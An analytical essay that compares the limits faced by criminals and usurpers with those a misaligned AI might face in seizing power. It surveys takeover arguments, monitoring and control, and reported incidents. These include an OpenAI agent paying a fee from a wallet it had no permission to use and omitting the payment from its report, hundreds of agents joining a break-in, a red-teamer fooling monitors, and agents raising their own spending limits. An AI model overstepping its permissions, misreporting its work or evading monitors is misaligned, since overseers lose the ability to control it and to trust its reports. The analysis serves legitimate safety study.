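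On this evidence, officials hold more criminal influence than outside groups. But the scores are expert judgements, and the category for officials ranges from low-level corruption to full state capture. Experts may also find it easier to judge a notorious government than a secretive gang. The scores don't distinguish a trafficker who bought an office from an official who turned to crime after taking office.

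Governments also use criminals for their own purposes. GI-TOC's *Prisoners dilemma* (2026) argues that states increasingly do so and that crime is now a recognised instrument of state power, alongside diplomacy and intelligence. A gang that works for a government may be very influential, but the government can usually replace it.

### The step to national rule

Criminal influence is common. Tens of millions of Latin Americans live under some form of criminal governance, and officials with criminal interests are powerful in two in five countries. Most of this influence is local or depends on a state that the criminals do not control. National rule won with criminal money is rare, and the search of the case histories found only partial examples.

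None of the studies described here measures the step from local control to national power. The Congo data include Laurent Kabila's rebel alliance, which marched from the east and took the capital in 1997. But the Rwandan and Ugandan armies did much of the fighting, and an assassin killed Kabila less than four years later. The data cover what armed groups did in villages and at mines, but not which groups could go on to take national power.

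To measure how often criminal groups go from local control to national power, a researcher would need a list of groups that had gained local control, including the forgotten ones, and would have to follow each one for years. The list would have to be very long. If none of 500 groups reached national power, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, because at that rate all 500 would fail about one time in twenty. A rate of 0.6 per cent is slightly above the one in 200 guessed for legal billionaires, so even 500 failures would not show that criminals do worse.

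## The argument over whether an AI would meet the same limits

Past criminals and usurpers depended on helpers who could inform on them and officials who could refuse orders. A misaligned AI might need fewer of either, since it could run many copies of itself at once and no court could imprison it. But it would need chips and electricity that other people own, and under present law it could not own anything.

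This table lists the constraints from earlier sections and shows whether each depends on the actor being human. We assume the AI can do whatever a skilled person can do at a computer.

| Constraint | Does it depend on a human actor? | What an AI would face |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | Partly | Copies may not inform on one another, but human helpers can |
| Loyalty bought with high pay | Partly | Copies need computing power instead of wages |
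| Costly monitoring | Partly | Copies can check copies, but may share blind spots |
| Imprisonment | Yes | Shutdown or retraining |
| Death | Yes | Deletion of every copy |
| Scarce attention | Mostly | A limit on how many copies the hardware can run |
| Seizable assets | No | Accounts and servers that a state can freeze or take |
| Unenforceable contracts | No | No right to own property or sue |
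| Legally run data centres and power | No | A heavier dependence than any person's |
| Organised resistance | No | Governments, companies and perhaps other AIs acting together |

### Limits that come from being human

In the earlier example, an illegal business with a hundred members had an 87 per cent chance each year that the police would catch someone who talked. People talk because they fear prison or have families to protect. Copies of an AI don't have these reasons, and if the model has an aim of its own, all the copies may share it. A business staffed by copies might therefore have no informants.

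But copies may not always take the same side. They share a trained model but can have different instructions, and a company can have one copy check another's work. If the checking copy follows its instructions, it will report what it finds. An AI avoids the informant problem only if its copies put a shared aim ahead of their individual instructions.

Copies of an AI can also fail together. Suppose the police have a 5 per cent chance each year of catching any given member of a hundred-person gang, independently of the others. The gang loses five members a year on average, and will almost certainly lose someone but practically never everyone. Now suppose a hundred copies share one flaw that would expose them all, and investigators have a 5 per cent chance of finding it each year. The average loss is still five a year, but the group loses either no copies or all of them. Over ten years, the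 chance of total loss is about 40 per cent.

Copies of one AI model would do better than people where a single informant can send the owner to prison, as in Reuter's theory, but people would do better in a group that can replace the members it loses, as the Jalisco cartel did for years. Using a mixture of different models would make a shared flaw less likely, but the models would also be less likely to share an aim, so some could become informants.

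The same problem affects monitoring. If a reviewer misses one error in ten, a second, independent reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce the misses to one in a hundred, but a copy of the first reviewer might miss the same errors.

An AI's clearest advantage is in attention. A drug lord can follow only a few deals closely, while an AI with enough hardware could assign a copy of itself to each one, and the copies would need no wages and would not retire.

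For an AI, shutdown and deletion take the place of prison and death, and may affect its behaviour in a similar way. An AI that expected its owner to replace it within months would have the short horizon of Olson's roving bandit. One that expected to last for centuries would have more reason to be patient, but it would share the stationary bandit's reason for treating its subjects well only if it needed what they produced.

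All of this assumes that the AI works alone. If it hires people, it has to pay them and rely on them not to talk, so it faces the same limits as a person who hires staff.

### Limits that come from the setting

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that AI systems have no legal rights or duties. They are the property of the companies that create them. Even an AI that never broke a law would therefore be in much the same position as Reuter's bookmakers. No court would enforce a contract in its name, and a lender would have nobody to sue.

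Seizure may be a greater danger to an AI than to a criminal, because an AI runs in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of power and are much harder to hide than laundered money. An AI could hold digital currency without a court's help, but the bitcoin mining pool LuBian also did this and lost $3.5 billion in two hours.

An AI would depend on data centres, a constraint with hardly any human equivalent. Escobar could hide in a house in Medellín and needed little more than food. A large population of AI copies needs specialised chips and a steady supply of electricity, and it stops working when either fails. People run the power stations, make the chips and repair the cooling systems, and most of them work for organisations that have to obey the law.

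Organised resistance also limits any actor, as Haiti's gangs found when foreign troops arrived. An AI that openly threatened several governments would give them a reason to cooperate against it, although they might do so too slowly.

### Why an AI might escape

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI far more capable than any person. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarises the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought such a system might have. They include improving its own design, hacking, manipulating people, earning vast wealth and inventing weapons that could overpower human armies.

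The argument assumes that one system, or a group of systems with a common aim, gains these abilities before anyone else can match them, that the abilities produce control over physical resources, and that humans cannot reverse the result. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that accepts the last premise, holding that nobody could regain control of a superintelligent AI activated before researchers had solved alignment. If all three premises are true, the structural constraints would only delay such an AI. An AI able to defeat the state, for example, would not need the state's courts to enforce its contracts.

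Karnofsky's own argument makes a much weaker assumption, that AIs are only as capable as people, and he expects them to win because there would be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Under his assumptions, the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research how to run more copies on each chip.

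Three hundred million copies would be one for about every 27 people on Earth. In the invented example used earlier, a ruler needed one enforcer for every 50 unwilling subjects, so that would be enough. But a copy on a server cannot patrol a street, and the number of copies depends on hardware. If each copy needed one kilowatt, also an invented figure, 300 million would use 300 gigawatts, well over half of average US electricity use. If copies had to think ten times as long to match a skilled person, the same hardware would run only a tenth as many.

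Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, and he sets aside the question of why they would. When critics suggest that AIs belonging to many companies and governments would balance one another, he replies that if the AIs coordinate, only the total strength of AIs against humans matters. This is true, but it means his argument depends mostly on the assumption of coordination. An AI with different aims might gain more by reporting the plot than by joining it.

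A common argument for why an AI would seek power is that power, resources and the ability to survive would help it reach almost any goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates this argument and adds that systems that do not prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. If so, the explanation that many rich criminals never wanted to govern would not apply to AIs. But power would help with almost any human goal too, and most rich people never attempt a coup, because coups are dangerous and they can get most of what they want without one. Power's usefulness would likewise give an AI a reason to seek it only if the expected gain exceeded the risk.

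In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for such a risk into six premises and gave each a probability. Multiplied together, these gave about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. The fifth premise concerns limits. He gave a 40 per cent chance that misaligned AIs whose power-seeking had caused over $1 trillion of damage would go on to permanently disempower nearly everyone. Although the risk worried him, he therefore thought that humans would more likely than not contain such AIs. His estimate is a personal judgement, but the premise separates an AI's ability to do enormous harm from its ability to take control, a distinction many other writers do not make.

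Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think nobody can predict how, just as a chess player cannot predict the moves of a much stronger computer but can predict that he will lose. The comparison is reasonable, but the argument also needs the premise that the AI starts with enough resources or can get them before anyone stops it. A chess computer starts with the same pieces as its opponent, and a good player would beat it if it had only a king and pawns against a full set.

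Some human precedents suggest that a weak starting position may not be decisive. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests to argue that a small group can defeat a much larger society. Hernán Cortés sailed to Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, against the orders of the governor of Cuba, and brought down the Aztec Empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized trading ports around the Indian Ocean with small Portuguese forces. Smallpox helped the Spaniards greatly, but disease does not explain Albuquerque's success.

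The premise is that an advantage in technology, experience or strategy can make up for a great disadvantage in numbers, so a group need not begin with more power than everyone else combined. The cases support this, but they also show how much Cortés relied on consent. The great majority of the army that took the Aztec capital were indigenous allies, many of whom had resented Aztec rule for years. An AI might also find human allies, but it would then depend on them.

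All three cases are also successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with similar weapons, and only four of them survived to reach Mexico. A fair estimate would have to count every such expedition. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. But in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

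### Why it might not

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to comparing human and artificial intelligence at all. They argue that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge, and AI is one of those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an advanced AI with people who also have AI, and doubt that the AI alone would be meaningfully more capable.

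Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as two steps. An AI becomes more capable, and it then gains enough power to cause a catastrophe. People who fear superintelligence usually expect the second step to follow from the first, so they concentrate on giving the AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may keep increasing but think people can withhold power. A company can limit a system's access to what its task requires and audit its work. The company is also unlikely to trust the system with important decisions until the system has done well on minor ones.

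Weber pointed out that modern officials use the state's money and weapons but don't own them. Similarly, an AI that manages a company's accounts uses the company's money without owning it, and the company can withdraw its access.

The argument depends on companies imposing these controls and on the controls working. An AI that behaves well on small tasks may do so because it has good aims or because it can tell that it would lose access if it behaved badly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem and note that defenders can use AI to detect deception and can examine a system's internal workings, which no police force can do with a suspect. Defenders can also test copies of a system in the same situation a thousand times, and no copy will remember the other tests.

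*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that gradual effects would not make AI continuous with past technologies, because a technology could spread slowly and still eventually act in ways no earlier tool did. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper study. This is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves out the systems that would matter most to anyone trying to seize a country.

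*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says he expects AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. An AI that raised more money for charity than human fundraisers would not settle this disagreement, since people often give willingly. A better test would ask people to do something that was against their interests and that they did not want to do. But an AI might not need to pass such a test, since the traffickers in the case histories paid police officers and seldom persuaded them to act against their interests.

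Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), also compare an AI with people who have AI tools. They argue that a loss of control requires two hypotheses to be true. The first is that powerful AIs with long-term goals will exist, and the second is that in several key fields the only powerful AIs will be those with long-term goals. If the second were false, people could defend themselves with AIs that do short, checkable tasks, such as finding bugs in software. They mostly dispute the second hypothesis.

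Their main reason is that intelligence helps less as plans get longer. If errors in a forecast double every two days, as they might in a chaotic system, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days. Plans for taking over a country last years and involve millions of people who react to one another, so even a brilliant planner might do little better than a competent one.

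Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above average. As evidence that they don't, they use the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85 and members of parliament about 0.7.

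The data support them less within a single occupation. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and the score rose with company size. People also become doctors or politicians for many reasons besides ability. And the test covers only the human range, so it cannot show what an AI could do with a thousand copies working at once.

A planner can also revise a plan as events unfold. Someone who wins 51 per cent of small, equal bets has about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them, though he has little idea by how much. An AI with a slight advantage in each week's decisions could likewise do well over ten years without predicting what will happen in the tenth. This works only if the other side keeps making bets it tends to lose, and a rival company or government would probably notice and change the terms.

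Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could train AIs for very long tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a reward for reaching a goal. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 per cent of attempts get through a hundred steps but only about 0.004 per cent get through a thousand, so the system rarely gets a reward to learn from. This argument is weaker now that developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models on complex tasks in mathematics and programming. Trainers can also reward progress along the way. Still, checking whether a program passes its tests is easier than checking whether a strategy for gaining political power is working.

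In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the premise that an AI could rapidly improve itself until it was far beyond human ability. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that growth meets bottlenecks and physical limits. A simple model shows how the pace of improvement depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes a year, and the AI does research twice as fast after each doubling. If each doubling also needs twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes a year. If it needs three times as much, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. But if it needs only 1.5 times as much, the doublings come faster and faster, and ability in the model grows past any limit within four years.

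Nobody knows the ratio, and it may change as research advances. If Thorstad is right about the ratio, the AI Bostrom describes, with superhuman abilities in every field, is much less likely. Thorstad's objection weakens Karnofsky's argument less, which depends only on very large numbers of human-level AIs.

### Machines in place of soldiers

Hume argued that even a tyrant has to persuade his soldiers to follow him. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was resisting a coup, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

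Machines that obeyed one person would seriously challenge the earlier argument about consent. The ruler of ten million unwilling people needed 200,000 enforcers, who might all change sides together. Nobody could win over the machines, and their obedience would not depend on guessing what the others were about to do. A usurper might then need almost no legitimacy.

But someone has to obtain the machines first. At a hypothetical $50,000 each, 200,000 of them would cost $10 billion, more than all the Mexican trafficking groups earned from exports in a year by the 2010 estimate. Factories would have to build them, and an army still made up of people would have to let them take up their positions. A trafficker who tried this would meet opposition long before he had enough machines.

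A president or a general would find this much easier, because he could order the machines lawfully and give defence as the reason. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes the extreme case as a commander who uses military AI to seize a country. It warns that oversight of such systems is already weak, since much of the work is secret, legislatures often lack access and AI companies are poorly placed to police governments. It also points out that an AI that perfectly obeyed a usurper would be catastrophic without being misaligned. In most of the case histories where a criminal ruler lasted, he had an office or an army before he had the criminal money, and automation would strengthen people who already have either.

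A misaligned AI could benefit in the same way if it already controlled the machines when it turned against its operators. It would not have to buy an army, but people would have had to build one and put the AI in charge. Consent would therefore still matter, but earlier, when officials decide what to automate and who can give orders. People under a human tyrant can decide each day whether to obey, but once machines had replaced them, they might have no later chance to refuse.

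To be fully independent, an AI ruler would also need machines that could generate electricity, make chips and carry out repairs without people. Until then, it would need many thousands of people to keep working, and could lose its hold on power if they stopped.

AI can also affect consent without replacing anyone. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and people, and argues that its most obvious power is currently in shaping what people take to be fact and how they interpret it. If governments rest on opinion, as Hume thought, this influence could matter a great deal, though changing what people believe about a government would not necessarily make them obey a new one.

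### The legal route

An AI might gain more by staying within the law. A company that sells AI services can advertise, borrow from banks and enforce its contracts, unlike the illegal businesses Reuter described. The leading AI companies take in tens of billions of dollars a year in 2026. Even $20 billion would be about three times the estimated export revenue of all the Mexican trafficking groups combined, and about twenty times the average for one major group. These figures are before costs, and AI is expensive to run, but a company can also raise money by selling shares.

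However, the money belongs to the company, and the AI gains power only if people let it make decisions. Narayanan himself expects something close to this, according to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post about an interview with him. The post describes a future in which chief executives could hand most or all of the big decisions in running a company to AI. An executive who always followed an AI's advice would still have the legal authority, but the AI would have much of what Weber called power. Nobody would have broken a law, and the AI would have little reason to break one while its influence was growing.

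A human ally would offer an AI similar advantages. A minister or company owner can sign contracts, hold property and give orders that officials are used to obeying. But using him to get around the structural constraints brings back the human ones, because he can betray the AI or be arrested, as the allies of many traffickers were.

Salib and Goldstein propose making part of the legal route official by giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They intend this to make people safer, and they base the proposal on a model of conflict.

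Under present law, a company has good reason to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals are only a 40 per cent match with its own if it can have one with an 80 per cent match. An AI that cares about its goals has reason to resist, which gives each side reason to strike first. The following payoffs are invented but have the structure Salib and Goldstein describe.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
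|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 5 each | Humans 0, AI 8 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 8, AI 0 | 2 each |

If the other side keeps the peace, a side gets 8 by attacking and 5 by staying peaceful. If the other side attacks, it gets 2 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better in both cases, so both sides attack and get 2, although both would have got 5 by keeping the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little deterrence, since it already expects to be shut down. A treaty would not help either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue to enforce it.

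Contracts for ordinary goods and services could change the payoffs. People might offer computing power, for example, and an AI might offer a cure for a disease. If continued trade were worth another 10 to each side, peace would be worth 15 and a successful attack only 8, so neither side would want to break the peace.

In this example, though, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 2 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace stable only if both sides already trust it to hold. Peace would also fail if the AI became strong enough to gain 20 from an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways, and present the rights as a foundation for further regulation of AIs.

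The rights would also remove two of the structural constraints, because the law would protect an AI's assets and courts would enforce its contracts. An AI might then become very rich without committing a crime. Courts would also have to decide how to count AIs, a problem that AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses. For example, if a thousand copies of a model each sign a contract, it is unclear whether they are one party or a thousand.

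The proposal works only as long as people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could make this last longer than many expect. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 reports, while a person can produce one design or one report. To produce a report, the AI gives up two designs, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades the person one and a half designs for a report, both gain, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

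But this shows only that the AI gains more from trading with people than from leaving them alone. It might gain even more by taking the land and electricity that people use and running more copies of itself. Whether it could would depend on the same structural constraints, including who controlled the power stations and the weapons.

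## What AI systems have so far done with money and access

AI systems already handle bank accounts, payments and digital currency. Criminals have used AI in thefts worth tens of millions of dollars. A few AI agents (systems that carry out tasks themselves by running programs or using websites) have also used money or accounts without permission.

When a criminal uses AI to commit fraud, the aim and the profit are the criminal's, so the case shows only how much the AI helped. An agent that does something its user never asked for is better evidence of how AI behaves when no criminal is directing it. Controlled tests, in which nobody loses money, show what a system can do under conditions researchers chose, but not how often it would do it elsewhere.

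### Criminals with AI tools

In February 2026 fraudsters took €95 million ($108 million) from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Fideuram's chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a deal abroad. A caller then confirmed the request, using AI to imitate the voice of a lawyer Molesini knew. Molesini told the finance department to send the money, mostly to China and Hong Kong. The newspaper *Corriere della Sera* first reported the fraud in September. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) gives much the same account, citing two unnamed sources who said that prosecutors were not investigating Molesini.

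Reports differ on how much money was recovered. According to Reuters, about €53 million was recovered and about €36 million is missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. Gli Stati Generali's *Il falso WhatsApp di Messina, la voce clonata con l'AI* puts the recovered sum at €59 million, but lists only €40 million from a Chinese bank and €13 million in Portugal. The recovered share is 56 or 62 per cent, depending on the report. It includes frozen money, since L'Unione Sarda's *Truffa a Fideuram con un falso WhatsApp e una voce modificata* attributes the Portuguese part to a judge's seizure order in May. The missing money had already passed through the Portuguese bank and been converted to bitcoin.

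The AI's only known role was to make one phone call convincing. The chairman had the authority to move €95 million, and the fraudsters needed to use that authority only briefly. They also needed bank accounts in several countries, which investigators could freeze. Authorities generally seize 1 per cent or less of illicit money, but they recovered a far larger share in this case. This is unsurprising, because Fideuram knew exactly how much it had lost and quickly began looking for it.

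A group called CyberCartel seems to have given AI a larger role. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) describes a 21 October report by Straiker, a cybersecurity start-up. Straiker said the group had combined Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Moonshot AI's Kimi in one system and aimed it at more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America.

The figure of 400 is the number of targets, and Business Today warns against reading it as the number of successful attacks. But the full headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* describes data stolen from over 400 institutions. Straiker did not name the banks, and according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, it did not say how many the group had broken into or how much money it had taken.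 The technology news site The Information examined stolen records from one institution, but nobody has independently verified the whole campaign. Straiker is also a security start-up, which may gain customers from an alarming discovery.

Straiker found a database containing 903 account numbers, or about two for each target. CyberCartel may have more data elsewhere, but the database is not yet evidence of a great fortune. The group had been active since at least 2012 and used prewritten attack code when the models refused to help. AI apparently let an existing gang attack more institutions and do so faster.

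A criminal can also use AI to replace accomplices. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used its coding agent to steal data for extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. By Reuter's reasoning, such a criminal should be safer than the head of a gang, because he has fewer employees who could inform on him. But he depended on Anthropic as a supplier, and it could see what he was doing and disrupted his operation.

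He could have avoided that supplier by running a model on his own computers. Moonshot lets anyone download some of its Kimi models, and it cannot take back copies people already have. The criminal would need enough hardware to run the model, and might have to accept a less capable one.

Other criminals use AI in more ordinary ways. *Elastic finds AI-assisted banking fraud ring in Mexico* (Tarre, July 2026) describes attackers who apparently used a language model to help write much of their software. The security researchers who found the operation treated it as an example of criminals using AI in their daily work, without autonomous agents.

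### Agents in bank accounts

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 22 October 2026, reported that large American banks had found unapproved AI agents inside customers' accounts. Most of these agents seem to have had the customer's permission but not the bank's. Customers had typically given an AI assistant their username and password, although most banks require people to log in themselves.

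Mills's unnamed sources also described agents that appeared to act independently of their users. In one example from CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, an agent phoned a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. Mills told CBS that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts. Neither she nor the banks said how often agents had exceeded their instructions.

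Little of this is on the record. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", while Mills's sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. Both can be true if the bank is blocking agents that customers sent. One executive told Mills that banks struggle to tell whether a customer authorised an agent or the agent got into the account by itself. Banks may therefore be missing some rogue agents and mistaking some authorised agents for rogue ones.

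JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting agents. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank. The head of the broker Charles Schwab now expects a daily report of how often his company has blocked an agent, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*.

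Most banks have allowed AI agents read-only access to customers' accounts or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can see that a customer spends $600 a month in restaurants, but it cannot pay for a meal or move the money. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also suggested read-only access as a compromise. He objected to treating customer-authorised agents as cyberattacks.

A bank can restrict an AI agent to read-only access only if it recognises the agent, and an agent that logs in with the customer's password can look much like the customer.

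### Agents that exceed their instructions

An OpenAI research model went further than the known cases in the banks. On 26 June 2026 the company told it to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run the code on a test network. This required a fee in test tokens, which have little real value. The model had no tokens and no permission to spend any. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model paid the fee from a wallet it had no permission to use and left the payment out of its final report.

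The model's logs contain reasoning about whether it had permission. It went ahead partly because the tokens had no cash value, so the case is weak evidence that it would have taken real money. The omission from its report is more worrying. OpenAI found the payment only on 25 September, three months later, while auditing earlier runs.

The model took what it needed to finish its task, and nothing in the account suggests it tried to collect more. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems, had already seen similar behaviour while studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

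In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Hundreds of agents can therefore cooperate in breaking rules without the wages, threats or family ties that hold a criminal gang together. About 500 agents did not join, but the numbers alone do not show whether they refused or never learned of the attack. The difference matters for the informant problem because an agent that knows about an attack and refuses to take part might also report the others.

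### The developers' response

After the wallet incident, OpenAI added protections to keep models off the internet in similar tests. It also extended its monitoring to all model activity and set up an immediate alert to security staff if a model goes online without permission. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list of misaligned behaviour contained 19 incidents. In the CyberCartel case, Anthropic revoked a compromised credential that gave access to Claude, and xAI began examining the use of Grok.

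On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for a new model from November to January to improve its safeguards. It is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

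Part of this work protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates. Anyone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic being able to monitor it or cut off access, and so could an AI that copied its own weights to outside computers. Anthropic has therefore set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

A researcher from METR, an outside group, tested Anthropic's monitoring by working inside the company and playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models at the time reasoned through hard tasks in ordinary language, which a monitor can read, so METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. That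 conclusion depends on companies reading the reasoning promptly. OpenAI had the wallet model's reasoning in its logs too, but took three months to find the payment.

### Controlled tests

Anthropic's 2025 test of AI agents used smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. A thief who finds a flaw in one may be able to take its money without deceiving a banker. The researchers had agents attack simulated copies of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. To exclude thefts the models might have read about, the researchers looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. The agents took a simulated $4.6 million from these contracts.

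Someone had already exploited flaws in all of those contracts, so the sum does not measure what an agent could earn by searching for new flaws. The researchers also tested 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 found two exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings, and cost $3,476 to run, leaving a profit of $218.

Halving the running cost would have raised the profit to $1,956, nine times as much. A small fall in the price of computing could make this kind of theft much more attractive. But a thief can take the money exposed by each flaw only once, and contract writers can use the same models to find flaws before depositing any money.

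HeadTopics' *วิจัย AI Agent ขยายวงเงินคริปโตเอง 9 ใน 10 รุ่นไม่ปลอดภัย* reports that nine of ten models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale raised their own spending limits without permission in order to finish a task.

An AI can also get money by asking for it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, and that it also out-persuaded champion debaters. A fraudster could use the same ability on far more people than he could personally speak to, though people may be more careful with a stranger who wants their savings than with one who wants a small gift.

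### Earning, keeping and ruling

The $108 million from Fideuram is the largest sum in these cases. It is about a twentieth of the fortune that *Forbes* credited to Escobar in 1987, and about 3 per cent of what hackers took from LuBian in 2020. AI has therefore not visibly raised the maximum that one criminal or group can take. It may do more to increase the number of thefts, since a criminal can now attack many targets with few accomplices. No agent that exceeded its instructions is known to have taken anything of much value. In the smart-contract test, searching for new flaws made hardly any profit, but the test used models from 2025, and newer ones are more capable. The most successful thefts may also be missing from this evidence, as with human crime.

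The Fideuram fraudsters may have kept about two-fifths of the money, apparently by moving it into bitcoin before investigators could freeze it. No report describes AI helping with that step. To keep money for itself, an AI would first have to stay running without its developer's consent. In the first half of 2026, METR thought that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But it thought they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

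There is only indirect evidence about whether an AI could rule. The Hugging Face attack suggests that an AI might find willing helpers among other agents, and the donation experiment suggests that it could win over some people. But a ruler needs officials and soldiers to keep obeying even when it is against their interests, which is more than the single decision a donor makes. METR also found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents than at engineering, and anyone trying to take over a government would need all three of those weaker skills.

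No AI system is known to have tried to take control of a country, so the absence of AI rulers so far could reflect what these systems were trying to do as much as what they were able to do. It is therefore much weaker evidence of an upper limit than Escobar's failure, since he tried to enter national politics and others stopped him.
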